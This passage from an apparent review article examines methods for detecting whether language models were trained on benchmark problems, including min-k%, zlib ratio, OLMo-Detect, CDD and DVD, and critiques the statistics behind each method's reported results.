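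This is the most direct evidence that min-k% reflected the period of the text. A model trained on Wikipedia up to 2020 has learned about the people and events of those years, so it predicts an unseen article about them better than an article about 2023. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with newly written problems may likewise mistake a change in subject matter for memorisation.

Maini and colleagues found that the AUC of min-k% ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across different random samples from the Pile. A single good result on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. No method they tried worked on all 20 of the Pile's subsets, although some did well on particular ones. They proposed combining many scores over a whole dataset.

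### Why the scores were so weak

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that one pass through a huge collection leaves little trace of any single text. In models that other researchers had trained for several passes over the same data, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. Duan and colleagues also tested Pythia at successive points in its single pass, each time using members from the latest 100 training steps so that the model had seen them equally recently. After an early peak, the scores generally became less accurate as training continued. Duan and colleagues suggest that a model overfits less once it has seen more text.

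The second explanation is that ordinary documents share quotations, stock phrases and boilerplate, so a model has usually trained on parts of a text even when the whole text was not in its training data. To test this, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20 per cent of their seven-word sequences in the training data. The AUC of min-k% rose from 0.512 to 0.792 on biomedical papers and from 0.530 to 0.734 on arXiv papers.

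But Duan and colleagues warn that the filter also selects unusual documents. *SoK* ran its word counter on the filtered data and obtained 0.783 on the biomedical papers and 0.730 on the arXiv papers, almost the same as min-k%. The apparent improvement may therefore come mostly or entirely from a difference in vocabulary. The same doubt applies to computer code from GitHub, the one clear exception in the main results. Min-k% scored 0.683 there, after a much milder filter, and the word counter scored 0.679.

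Overlap matters for contamination because a leaked problem is often a reworded copy. Duan and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning, then applied a perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of texts the model had not trained on. The threshold flagged only 2.5 per cent of the altered arXiv texts and 2.3 per cent of the altered Wikipedia texts, so the altered texts looked less like training data than unseen texts did. The replacements were probably less natural than the original words, which would also raise perplexity, so a fluent rewording might be flagged more often. Still, someone who checks a slightly edited problem with perplexity could easily miss that the model had trained on the original.

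Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* reports results on both WikiMIA and MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, and describes MIMIR as harder because its members and non-members differ so little. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also uses both. In its results, min-k% found between 14 and 20 per cent of WikiMIA's members when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members, depending on the model and the version of the text. The share was this low even though the difference in dates between members and non-members helped min-k% tell them apart.

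### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The Pile results concern pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, compared pre-training with fine-tuning. They reviewed 50 papers, sorted the assumptions behind the detection methods into eight kinds, and tested three of them: that a model gives texts it was trained on a higher probability, that it ranks their actual tokens among its top few choices, and that its next-token entropy is lower on them. Each test used up to 1,000 texts from a dataset's training portion and up to 1,000 from its held-out portion.

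On pre-training data, all three assumptions did little better than chance. One of the datasets, AlgebraicStack, is a collection of mathematical proofs and code on which the open model OLMo 2 had trained. With the 7-billion-parameter version, perplexity scored 0.485 on proofs written for the program Coq and 0.516 on proofs written for Isabelle. Formal proofs are very different from word problems, so this shows only that mathematical content does not in itself make training data easy to detect.

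Fine-tuning gave mixed results, even within one model. BioMistral-NLU-7B is a medical model fine-tuned for two passes over its data. On one of its datasets, the perplexity of the first 200 tokens separated seen from unseen texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994 and average perplexities of 1.4 for seen texts and 3.0 for unseen texts. On another, the averages were 1.7 and 1.8, and the AUC was only 0.589. The number of passes was the same, so the difference must have come from the data.

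The results also depended on which tokens were scored. When only the first 50 tokens of each text were scored, the AUC on the first dataset fell from 0.994 to 0.625. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the instructions at the start of each text, which the model does not learn to predict.

Fu and colleagues also paired seen texts from one kind of source with unseen texts from another. Pythia's AUC was high when the seen texts came from a source that was easy to predict and low when they came from one that was hard to predict. The choice of sources could produce almost any AUC, whether or not the model had trained on the texts.

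### OLMo-Detect

By 2024, it was clear that a fair test needed members and non-members that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. The Pile's random split comes close, but Pythia went through only the first stage of a modern model's training, and a leaked test problem may well enter the training data at a later stage. Shi, Xiang and colleagues built OLMo-Detect, published in October 2026, to cover the later stages as well. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters whose training data are fully public.

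OLMo 2's developers trained it in three stages. Pre-training used several trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. Mid-training used a smaller, better selection of text with more mathematics, while the developers gradually reduced the size of the training steps. Post-training taught the model to follow instructions, partly by fine-tuning on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OLMo-Detect takes texts from nine sources spread across these stages.

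The researchers chose the non-members first. They used a source's official held-out portion if it had one, and otherwise used documents from the same source that the OLMo 2 developers had left out. Many of those documents had been left out for low quality, so the researchers took the ones that scored just below the cut-off. For web pages, the non-members had an average quality score of 0.01809, against a cut-off of 0.01811.

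They then removed near-copies with a 13-gram filter. This checked every sequence of 13 consecutive tokens in a candidate text against the model's entire training data, and they rejected the text if 20 per cent or more of its sequences appeared there. MIMIR had allowed up to 80 per cent. In the texts that survived, an average of 5.31 per cent of the sequences appeared in the training data. No texts from arXiv papers or AlgebraicStack survived, so the benchmark leaves out both sources.

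The members were chosen last, to resemble the non-members in quality, date and vocabulary. A search program started with a random selection of training texts and tried ten million swaps, keeping mainly those that brought the word frequencies and dates closer to those of the non-members. The two groups had to contain the same number of texts and have almost the same total length. For academic papers, the average dates of the two groups ended up one day apart.

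Finally, the researchers trained a word-counting classifier like the one in *SoK*. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source, averaging 0.50, so vocabulary alone no longer separated members from non-members. *SoK* cautions that a score near 0.5 does not rule out subtler differences. The 13-gram filter could cause such differences, because it removes the non-members that most resemble the training data, and matching single words does not fully undo that. Any remaining bias of this kind would make the detectors look better than they are.

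These are the average AUCs over the four model sizes:

| Method | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib ratio | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-k% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Self-Critique | not tested | not tested | 0.47 | 0.47 |

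CDD measures how alike a model's repeated answers are, and Self-Critique compares the entropy of two answers to the same problem. Both were designed for problems that have answers, but most of OLMo-Detect is other kinds of text, so their averages are weak evidence of how well they would work on a mathematics benchmark. Self-Critique was tested on only two of the nine sources.

The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest scores, performs only slightly better than min-k% and perplexity, but all three clearly beat Min-K%++, which was designed to improve on min-k%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suggest that when Min-K%++ adjusts for the alternative tokens, it removes some of the evidence of training along with the ordinary variation.

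An average AUC of 0.68 is of little use for judging a single text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-members, the zlib ratio identified 28 per cent of members. Labelled examples hardly helped, since the best method trained on known members and non-members also averaged 0.68, and its AUC fell to 0.61 when its training examples came from different sources than the texts it classified.

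### The exception: GSM8K

The scores of members and non-members differed much more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, than they did on average. The mid-training data included the training portion of GSM8K, with solutions. OLMo-Detect uses 1,040 of these problems as members and 1,040 from GSM8K's official test portion as non-members. The zlib ratio separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

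The result held for OLMo 3, the next generation. Shi, Xiang and colleagues checked that its training data contained the same members and none of the non-members. The zlib ratio scored 0.98 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.00 with the 32-billion-parameter model. The five best methods averaged 0.97 and 0.99, respectively.

Probability scores can work on GSM8K, despite the near-chance results on web text in the Pile experiments. This finding is as important for contamination research as the near-chance results, because GSM8K is the kind of benchmark that auditors worry about.

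Mathematical content is not the reason. The next table gives the average AUC of the eight methods that scored at least 0.60 overall, and how often each text occurred in training. Both figures are averaged over the four model sizes.

| Source | Occurrences in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems with solutions | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K problems used in reinforcement learning | 1.25 | 0.90 |
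| MATH problems used in reinforcement learning | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics questions from Stack Exchange | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Programming questions from Stack Overflow | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical web pages | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| General web pages | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Academic papers | 1.12 | 0.50 |

The top three sources are what Shi, Xiang and colleagues call curated mathematics, meaning deliberately compiled problem sets. Mathematical text collected from the web is about as hard to detect as other web text.

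Repetition does not explain the difference either. The mathematics questions from Stack Exchange are the best comparison, because OLMo 2 was trained on them in the same stage as GSM8K and exactly as often. Their AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.88 for GSM8K. General web pages occurred more often still and were also hard to detect. Because the Stack Exchange questions and GSM8K were used in the same stage, timing cannot be the main cause of the difference between them.

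Shi, Xiang and colleagues also point out that the MATH problems were easier to detect than general web pages, although the MATH problems occurred only 1.5 times. This comparison is less convincing because the counts for the two reinforcement-learning sources seem to cover only the reinforcement-learning runs. The GSM8K problems in the second row come from the same training portion as those in the first, so mid-training had already included them. Reinforcement learning of this kind trains a model on its own answers and does not teach it to predict the question, so the AUC of 0.90 is probably due in large part to the earlier copies.

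OLMo 2's training data probably also contained reworded copies of the training problems. Its fine-tuning data included 50,000 items from OpenMathInstruct 2, which another language model generated from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. A count of exact occurrences leaves these copies out, and the test problems had none like them. People often build new training sets from well-known problem sets, but rarely from a Stack Exchange thread. The reworded copies could account for part of the gap, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

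Another likely reason is that GSM8K problems resemble one another. They have similar lengths, vocabulary and difficulty, while web pages range from recipes to legal notices. This matters because an AUC depends on how far training shifts a score compared with how much the score already varies between texts, so a modest effect of training is easier to detect when the texts are alike. As an invented example, suppose that training lowers the log-perplexity of every text by 0.2, and that log-perplexity is normally distributed among both seen and unseen texts. If its standard deviation is 0.6 between web pages, the AUC is about 0.59. If its standard deviation is 0.12 between word problems, the same shift gives an AUC of about 0.88.

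However, uniformity alone is not enough. The Pile contains DM Mathematics, a very uniform set of exercises that a program generated from templates. When Duan and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on it, perplexity scored 0.485 and min-k% 0.495. On average, 72.8 per cent of the seven-word sequences in an unseen exercise also appeared in the training data. Training on some of these exercises probably makes the unseen ones just as predictable, which leaves no difference to detect. People wrote the GSM8K problems individually, with different names, settings and numbers, so each problem gives a model more to memorise.

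Another possible explanation is that GSM8K's training and test portions differed from the start. The word counter's score of 0.52 makes a large difference in vocabulary unlikely. Repeating the test on OLMo 3 does not rule out this explanation, because it used the same two groups of problems and would reproduce any difference between them. A better check would be to score both groups with a model that had never trained on GSM8K. If the AUC then fell to about 0.5, a difference between the portions could not be the cause.

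The rise with model size also has more than one possible cause. The larger models had both more capacity to memorise and more training on the GSM8K problems, and the results do not separate the two effects. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the problems once in mid-training. The developers made the 7-billion-parameter model by averaging the weights of three training runs, each with one pass over the problems. For each of the two larger models, they averaged four runs, three with two passes and one with four.

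How a problem reached the model may therefore matter a great deal. If a developer adds a benchmark to the mid-training data as a clean set of questions and solutions, perplexity or the zlib ratio has a good chance of revealing it, provided the auditor has comparable unseen problems. If the same problem was on one forum page among billions, the AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62 for web text are a better guide to how well these scores would work. The GSM8K result also depends on the score used. ReCaLL, for example, places a text known to be unseen in front of the candidate, on the assumption that this will lower the probability of members more than that of non-members. On GSM8K, the added problem acted as a worked example and made members easier to predict. ReCaLL's AUC was 0.10, which means it separated the groups well but in the wrong direction.

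### When the groups no longer match

Shi, Xiang and colleagues also ran a version without matching, in which they kept the same non-members but chose the members at random from each source, regardless of quality, date or vocabulary. This version covers seven of the nine sources, leaving out GSM8K and the reinforcement-learning problems because random selection hardly changed the vocabulary there.

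Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven sources. The largest increase was 0.42 and the largest decrease was 0.31. Distribution shift often made the detectors look worse here, whereas earlier critics had mainly warned that it makes them look too good, as it did on WikiMIA.

In the matched version of the mathematical web pages, members and non-members both date from October 2019 on average. In the random version, the members' average date was October 2011, and their vocabulary differed more from that of the non-members. The AUC of perplexity was 0.29 higher in the random version, at about 0.9 compared with about 0.6, and that of min-k% was 0.23 higher. The AUC of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31, from about 0.65 to about 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

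Length may be part of the reason. The random members had the same average length as the non-members, but the members' average could have come from many short pages and a few very long ones. Short pages get a higher zlib ratio, which makes them look unseen, while length affects perplexity less. Whatever the cause, perplexity and the zlib ratio gave opposite results for which of these pages the model had trained on.

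## Repeated sampling: when training makes answers alike, and when it makes them vary

An auditor who can see only a model's answers can ask the same question many times and compare the replies. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, built a detector called CDD on this idea. They expected a model to give nearly the same answer each time if it had trained on the problem, and to vary its wording if it had not. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, instead treat unusually large variation between samples as the sign of training, at least when the model trained on reworded copies. Each detector did better than its rivals in its inventors' own tests.

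### How CDD works

For each problem, the auditor:

1. gets the model's greedy answer, at temperature 0;
2. draws 50 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.8;
3. measures the edit distance between each sample and the greedy answer, which is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other (an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token);
4. computes the peakedness, which is the share of samples that nearly match the greedy answer;
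5. flags the problem if the peakedness is above a threshold.

As a formula,

peakedness = (number of samples with edit distance ≤ α·l) / (number of samples),

where l is the length of the longest sample in tokens, capped at 100. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.05, so a near-match may differ from the greedy answer by at most five edits, or by two if the longest sample has only 40 tokens.

CDD's default threshold is 0.01. With 50 samples, peakedness can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, so a single near-match is enough to flag the problem. The other 49 samples may be completely different, so the model's answers need not be as uniform as the word "peakedness" suggests. The result also depends on how many samples the auditor draws. If each sample has a 2 per cent chance of being a near-match, CDD flags the problem 64 per cent of the time with 50 samples and 18 per cent of the time with 10.

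CDD compares the samples with the greedy answer instead of the published solution because a model may have trained on a different solution.

### The argument from probability

To justify the method, Dong and colleagues calculate that if a model gives its output tokens an average probability of 0.95, the chance that two samples share the same 100 tokens is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006. They conclude that if a model keeps producing identical or very similar texts, memorisation is the most likely cause.

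The arithmetic is roughly right, but the conclusion depends on the two numbers used. The next table gives the chance that a sample exactly reproduces a given answer if every token in that answer has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | 20-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A model could reach 0.99 without having seen the problem, if the problem is easy and has one standard solution.

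The calculation also describes a different procedure from CDD, which draws 50 samples and needs only one near-match. If each sample has a 0.006 chance of reproducing the greedy answer exactly, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is about 26 per cent. Sampling at temperature 0.8 raises this much further, because a token with probability 0.95 at temperature 1 has a probability of at least 0.975 at temperature 0.8. A sample then reproduces a 100-token answer at least 8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 50 samples almost certainly will. Under the argument's own assumption, CDD would therefore flag nearly every problem, even without the allowance of five edits.

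Real models are often much less certain than that. Dong and colleagues measured how often two samples matched exactly when CodeLlama, a programming model from Meta, answered HumanEval problems. Before training on HumanEval, 0.35 per cent of pairs matched, and after one exposure, more than 20 times as many did. This is better evidence for CDD than the calculation, but it comes from a model that solved only about 22 per cent of HumanEval problems. A model that solves most of them might repeat itself far more often without any exposure.

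### The DetCon results

To test CDD, Dong and colleagues built DetCon, a collection of 2,224 cases, half of them contaminated. Each case pairs a model with a test problem, and the task is to detect whether the model was trained on that problem. The programming cases use HumanEval with CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B, and the reasoning cases use GSM8K with Llama 2-7B and Bloom-7B.

For the contaminated cases, they fine-tuned the models with LoRA for 1 to 20 passes over the test problems. They varied the learning rate and mixed in different amounts of other text, in some runs none at all. Some models trained on the original problems and others on reworded copies with a different correct solution, most of which ChatGPT wrote. These are the AUCs:

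| Method | Programming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.761 | 0.846 |
| Min-k% | 0.565 | 0.698 |
| Perplexity | 0.491 | 0.699 |

Min-k% and perplexity scored the published answer, with the question as context. CDD did better than both, although it used only the text of the model's replies.

However, all the clean cases came from models without fine-tuning, while the contaminated cases came from fine-tuned copies of the same models. The two groups therefore differed both in whether the model had trained on the problem and in whether it had been fine-tuned at all. Fine-tuning on similar solutions teaches a model their length, layout and style, which can make its answers more alike on every problem of that kind. CDD could have scored well partly by detecting fine-tuning in general.

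An example from Dong and colleagues makes this plausible. HumanEval's problem 122 is to add up the numbers with at most two digits among the first k in a list. The published solution is one line of code. Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama wrote long programs with comments about special cases and running time, and most of them were wrong. After two exposures, it wrote a line like the published one almost every time, usually with a different variable name. Training on this problem may have produced the change, but a model trained only on the other HumanEval solutions might also have learned to write short programs without comments. A good programmer would also probably write that line every time.

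A fairer clean case would use the same fine-tuned model on a problem that wasn't in its fine-tuning data. Dong and colleagues checked accuracy in roughly this way and found that as CodeLlama trained on HumanEval, its accuracy on MBPP, a similar set of exercises, stayed flat or fell. But DetCon's clean cases don't include those fine-tuned models' peakedness on MBPP.

They also acknowledge a problem that could instead understate CDD's accuracy. They assumed that the four original models had never seen HumanEval or GSM8K. If some had, DetCon labels contaminated cases as clean, and CDD's correct detections of them count as errors.

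Dong and colleagues also use repetition to correct inflated scores. Their method, TED, discards every sample within two edits of the greedy answer, removes duplicates and grades the rest. In one experiment, 20 exposures had raised a model's accuracy from 22 to 93 per cent, and TED lowered it to 31 per cent. The clean model's score fell only from 22 to 21 per cent. But that model rarely repeated itself, so this result is weak evidence of how TED would affect a capable model. If a model solves an easy problem the same way each time without having seen it, TED discards those correct answers.

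### What CDD found in released models

Dong and colleagues also applied CDD to ChatGPT, but flagged a problem only if more than 20 per cent of the samples were identical to the greedy answer. This much stricter rule flagged 24 per cent of HumanEval problems for an earlier version of ChatGPT and 41 per cent for a later one.

For comparison, they changed HumanEval's function headers and example tests and translated its descriptions into German, French and Chinese. On the rewritten problems, the flagged shares fell to 10 and 11 per cent. Accuracy fell from 61 to 43 per cent for the earlier version of ChatGPT and from 72 to 47 per cent for the later one. Memorisation of the original wording would produce this pattern, but so would translation if ChatGPT was worse at following instructions in those languages or gave more varied answers in them.

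Their other comparison used 90 programming-contest problems published after ChatGPT's training cut-off. CDD flagged none, but ChatGPT solved only 6 to 8 per cent of them. A model is unlikely to give the same answer repeatedly to a problem it cannot solve, so the result does not show how often CDD would flag new problems that the model can solve.

In a longer version of *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues applied the strict rule to models with public weights. For three model families, they compared the base model with a version trained further to follow instructions.

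| Model | Problems flagged, base version | Problems flagged, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 7.3% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 4.9% | 18.9% |

They suggest that instruction tuning probably introduced reworded copies of test problems. They also give a reason to doubt that higher ability explains the rise. A version of CodeLlama with extra training on Python solved more HumanEval problems than the instruction-tuned version, but CDD flagged fewer of them (9.1 per cent). So a model can solve more problems while repeating its answers less. But contamination may not be the cause of the rise, because instruction tuning also teaches a model a preferred style of answer, which could reduce variety on any problem. Testing this would require problems that none of the models could have seen but that they could often solve.

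The base version of CodeLlama-7B also supplied some of DetCon's clean cases. The strict rule flagged 12 of its 164 HumanEval answers, so either the model had already trained on some of these problems or CDD produces false positives even at the strict setting.

### Sela's experiments

In March 2026, Sela added the control that DetCon lacked, fine-tuning three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on problems from GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. For GSM8K, Sela trained each model on 300 ordinary problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 others, and held out another 100. Sela then tested whether CDD could distinguish the copied problems from the held-out ones in the same fine-tuned model. A general change in style would affect both groups, so it could not help CDD distinguish them.

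Sela trained the models in three ways: with a small LoRA (0.14 to 0.19 per cent of the model's size), with a large LoRA (4 to 6 per cent) and with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. These are some of the accuracies for the largest model after three passes over the data, where 0.50 is chance:

| Training | Copies | CDD, GSM8K | Perplexity, GSM8K | CDD, MATH | Perplexity, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
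| Small LoRA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Small LoRA | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Large LoRA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Large LoRA | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Large LoRA | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Full | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Full | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The three benchmarks gave 27 such conditions in total. Sela counted a method as better than chance if its accuracy exceeded 0.55. CDD beat chance by this measure in 7 conditions, perplexity in 26 and min-k% in 25. With a single copy of each problem, CDD's accuracy never exceeded 0.53.

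The count of 26 somewhat overstates how well perplexity did. For each method, Sela chose the threshold that worked best on the same problems used to measure accuracy. This raises the measured accuracy of any method whose scores vary, even at random. With 100 problems in each group, an uninformative score would still reach an accuracy above 0.55 about 30 per cent of the time, and with the 32 in each group that Sela had for HumanEval, about 60 per cent of the time. CDD gains little from this choice when it fails, because nearly all its scores are then zero. Perplexity's accuracies of 0.56 to 0.59 are therefore weak evidence that it detected anything.

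The AUCs do not depend on that choice, and they confirm the main result. With ten copies and the small LoRA, perplexity had AUCs of 0.86 on GSM8K, 0.66 on HumanEval and 0.78 on MATH, while CDD had 0.50 on all three.

The comparison's design favours perplexity in one respect. Sela measured the perplexity of the question, while CDD was applied to the answers. The models had trained on both questions and answers, so perplexity's advantage might shrink if a developer trained only on the answer tokens.

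CDD worked only when the model's outputs had collapsed, Sela's term for producing highly similar answers despite random sampling. In one GSM8K problem, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so the answer is 29. After training on ten copies of the problem for three passes with the small LoRA, the model's greedy answer was 42 and a sampled answer was 38. The model had learned the format of GSM8K solutions, including how they mark calculations, but could not reproduce this one. With full fine-tuning, both the greedy and sampled answers repeated the published solution word for word.

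Changing CDD's settings did not make it accurate. Sela tried 14 values of the similarity limit, the temperature and the number of samples with the largest model and the small LoRA, and accuracy never rose above 0.53. Training for 20 passes instead of 3, however, raised accuracy under the small LoRA to 0.92.

The results don't quite support Sela's claim that CDD goes abruptly from failure to success, with no zone in which it partly works. With the large LoRA, 20 passes and ten copies, CDD's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.64 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.93 for the largest.

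It is also unclear what decides whether outputs collapse. Sela argues that the number of trainable weights matters, and that this reconciles the new results with DetCon, because even a small LoRA on a model of 7 billion parameters has about 4 million of them. But full fine-tuning of the middle model changed 162 million weights, and CDD still scored 0.50 with ten copies and three passes. The large LoRA on the largest model changed only 25 million and scored 0.92, so the size of the whole model must matter too. On MATH, CDD scored 0.83 with the large LoRA and 0.51 with full fine-tuning. Solution length cannot explain this difference, even though long solutions are harder to repeat exactly, because the solutions were the same in both runs.

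Sela warns against extending these results to larger models, but other experiments suggest that size alone does not solve the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on test problems, and CDD's average AUC for each was between 0.50 and 0.56. Fine-tuning may leave different traces from pre-training, so Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, assembled mathematics problems that models had seen in ordinary pre-training and tested CDD on those.

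### Reworded copies

Most of these experiments used exact copies, but real training data also contains reworded ones, which standard filters mostly miss. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training items are reworded copies of a benchmark problem. When they fine-tuned models on data containing copies of MuSR problems in this proportion, accuracy on other MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Training on texts that merely resembled benchmark problems produced no such gain.

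Reworded copies also make contamination harder to detect from behaviour. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded copies of half the problems in MBPP. Accuracy rose by 2 points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. A detector that compares the two halves is unlikely to identify the contaminated one, because training raised accuracy on the other half at least as much.

Dong and colleagues reported that CDD still worked on reworded copies. In the longer version of their paper, they trained models on three versions of each problem. CDD had an AUC of 0.749, while perplexity had 0.389, well below chance. The fine-tuned models thus tended to give the published answer a lower probability than the original models did. A likely reason is that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. If training makes one wording more probable, others must become less probable,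 and the published answer may be among them.

But the clean cases in this test again came from models without fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues found that CDD barely worked on reworded copies.

The original problems came from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, and SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each problem by changing names and objects, moving it to a new setting, changing the numbers or reordering the text. For example, "16 students took part in a competition" became "A group of sixteen participants joined a contest". GPT-4o then checked that each rewrite was correct and equivalent to the original.

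The check was not very strict. In one original problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of one of five real numbers that add up to 8 and whose squares add up to 16. The answer is 16/5. In the rewritten version, the numbers add up to 10 and their squares to 20, which is possible only if all five equal 2, so the answer is 2. Both versions can be solved with the same inequality, but a model that memorised the second answer would get the first problem wrong, so any benefit would have to come from learning the method.

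### How DVD works

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the rewritten problems and then gave them the original ones. Their detector, DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution), begins like CDD, with 50 samples for each problem. It does not compare their wording. For each sample it takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and computes

D = (1/T) Σ log p(token), summed over those 20 tokens,

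where T is the length of the sample in tokens. A value of D near zero means that even the least likely tokens in the answer were fairly probable. The DVD score is the variance of D over the 50 samples:

DVD = (1/50) Σ (D − average D)².

A high score counts as evidence of contamination. DVD requires more access than CDD because the auditor needs the probabilities of the output tokens as well as the text.

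D resembles min-k%, but it uses a fixed number of tokens and divides by the length of the whole answer, so variation in length alone can produce a high score. Suppose that the 20 log-probabilities add up to −30 in every sample, but half the samples have 100 tokens and half have 300. D is then −0.30 for the short samples and −0.10 for the long ones, and the variance is 0.01, although the model's confidence in its least likely tokens was the same each time. A longer answer will usually contain more improbable tokens, which offsets part of this effect. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that DVD is sensitive to the length and format of the answer, and that problems with several valid solutions also raise the variance.

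They tested DVD on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model in two separate runs, one with full fine-tuning for one pass and the other with LoRA for ten passes. The next table gives the lowest and highest AUC across these eight runs.

| Method | Omni-MATH | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DVD | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.77 |
| CDD | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.61–0.69 | 0.36–0.46 |
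| Min-k% | 0.51–0.58 | 0.34–0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.54–0.57 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Loss | 0.56–0.65 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.54–0.58 | 0.38–0.43 |

DVD was the best method in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the largest model after full fine-tuning on Omni-MATH, where Min-K%++ scored 0.68 and DVD 0.67. DVD's score also depends on the number of tokens. With the 3-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, it was about 0.75 with 20 or 22 tokens but only about 0.58 at the worst settings. The default of 20 is therefore close to the best value for Omni-MATH, though DVD did about as well on SuperGPQA with the same setting.

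Liang and colleagues describe two of the other methods, "loss" and "perplexity", as measures of the same text, the original answer with the question as context. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so both should rank the problems in the same order and have the same AUC. But on SuperGPQA, after full fine-tuning, perplexity scored about 0.52 and loss about 0.41, so they cannot both measure what the description suggests. Summing the loss over the answer instead of averaging it could explain the gap, because the total would depend on the answer's length.

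On SuperGPQA, most of the likelihood scores were below 0.5, meaning that the official answers to contaminated problems tended to be less predictable to the models than the answers to clean ones. This may be because training on a new wording makes the old one less probable. Or the contaminated problems may have had less predictable answers from the start, which scoring both groups with the original models would reveal. Whatever the reason, an auditor who treated low perplexity as the sign of contamination would have suspected mostly clean problems.

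### Why training could produce both signs

Liang and colleagues explain the high variance with two states. When a model has trained on a reworded copy of a problem, some samples follow a memorised solution with high confidence throughout. In others, a randomly chosen token takes the model off that solution, and it works out the rest with less confidence. D is close to zero in the first state and lower in the second, so it varies widely between samples. A model that has not seen the problem is always in the second state, so D varies less.

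The evidence is a plot of the summed log-probabilities of the least likely tokens for 100 problems. The values form two peaks for contaminated problems and one for clean problems. The theory requires the model to sometimes recall and sometimes fail to recall the same problem. But if the plot pools different problems, the two peaks could come from some problems that the model always recalls and others that it never does.

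Their discussion of a case study also conflicts with the theory. They write that memorisation gives D "low and stable" values across samples and thereby a high variance, but stable values have a low variance. If a model remembered a solution every time, DVD should miss it.

The two-state model leads to the same conclusion. Let p be the chance that a sample follows the remembered solution. Let μ₁ and σ₁² be the mean and variance of D in that state, and μ₂ and σ₂² the mean and variance in the other. The total variance is

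p·σ₁² + (1 − p)·σ₂² + p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The first two terms are the variation within each state, and the last is the variation between states. The last term is zero when the model always or never recalls the solution, and largest when it recalls it half the time. As an invented example, suppose D averages −0.1 (standard deviation 0.02) when the model recalls the solution and −0.5 (standard deviation 0.1) when it does not.

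| Chance of recall | Variance within states | Variance between states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0144 | 0.0234 |
| 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.0400 | 0.0452 |
| 0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.0144 | 0.0158 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |

More training first raises the variance and then lowers it. Once the chance of recall passes about 94 per cent, the variance is lower than for a problem the model has never seen. So moderate memorisation could produce the high variance that DVD is designed to detect, and near-certain recall could produce the identical answers that CDD is designed to detect.

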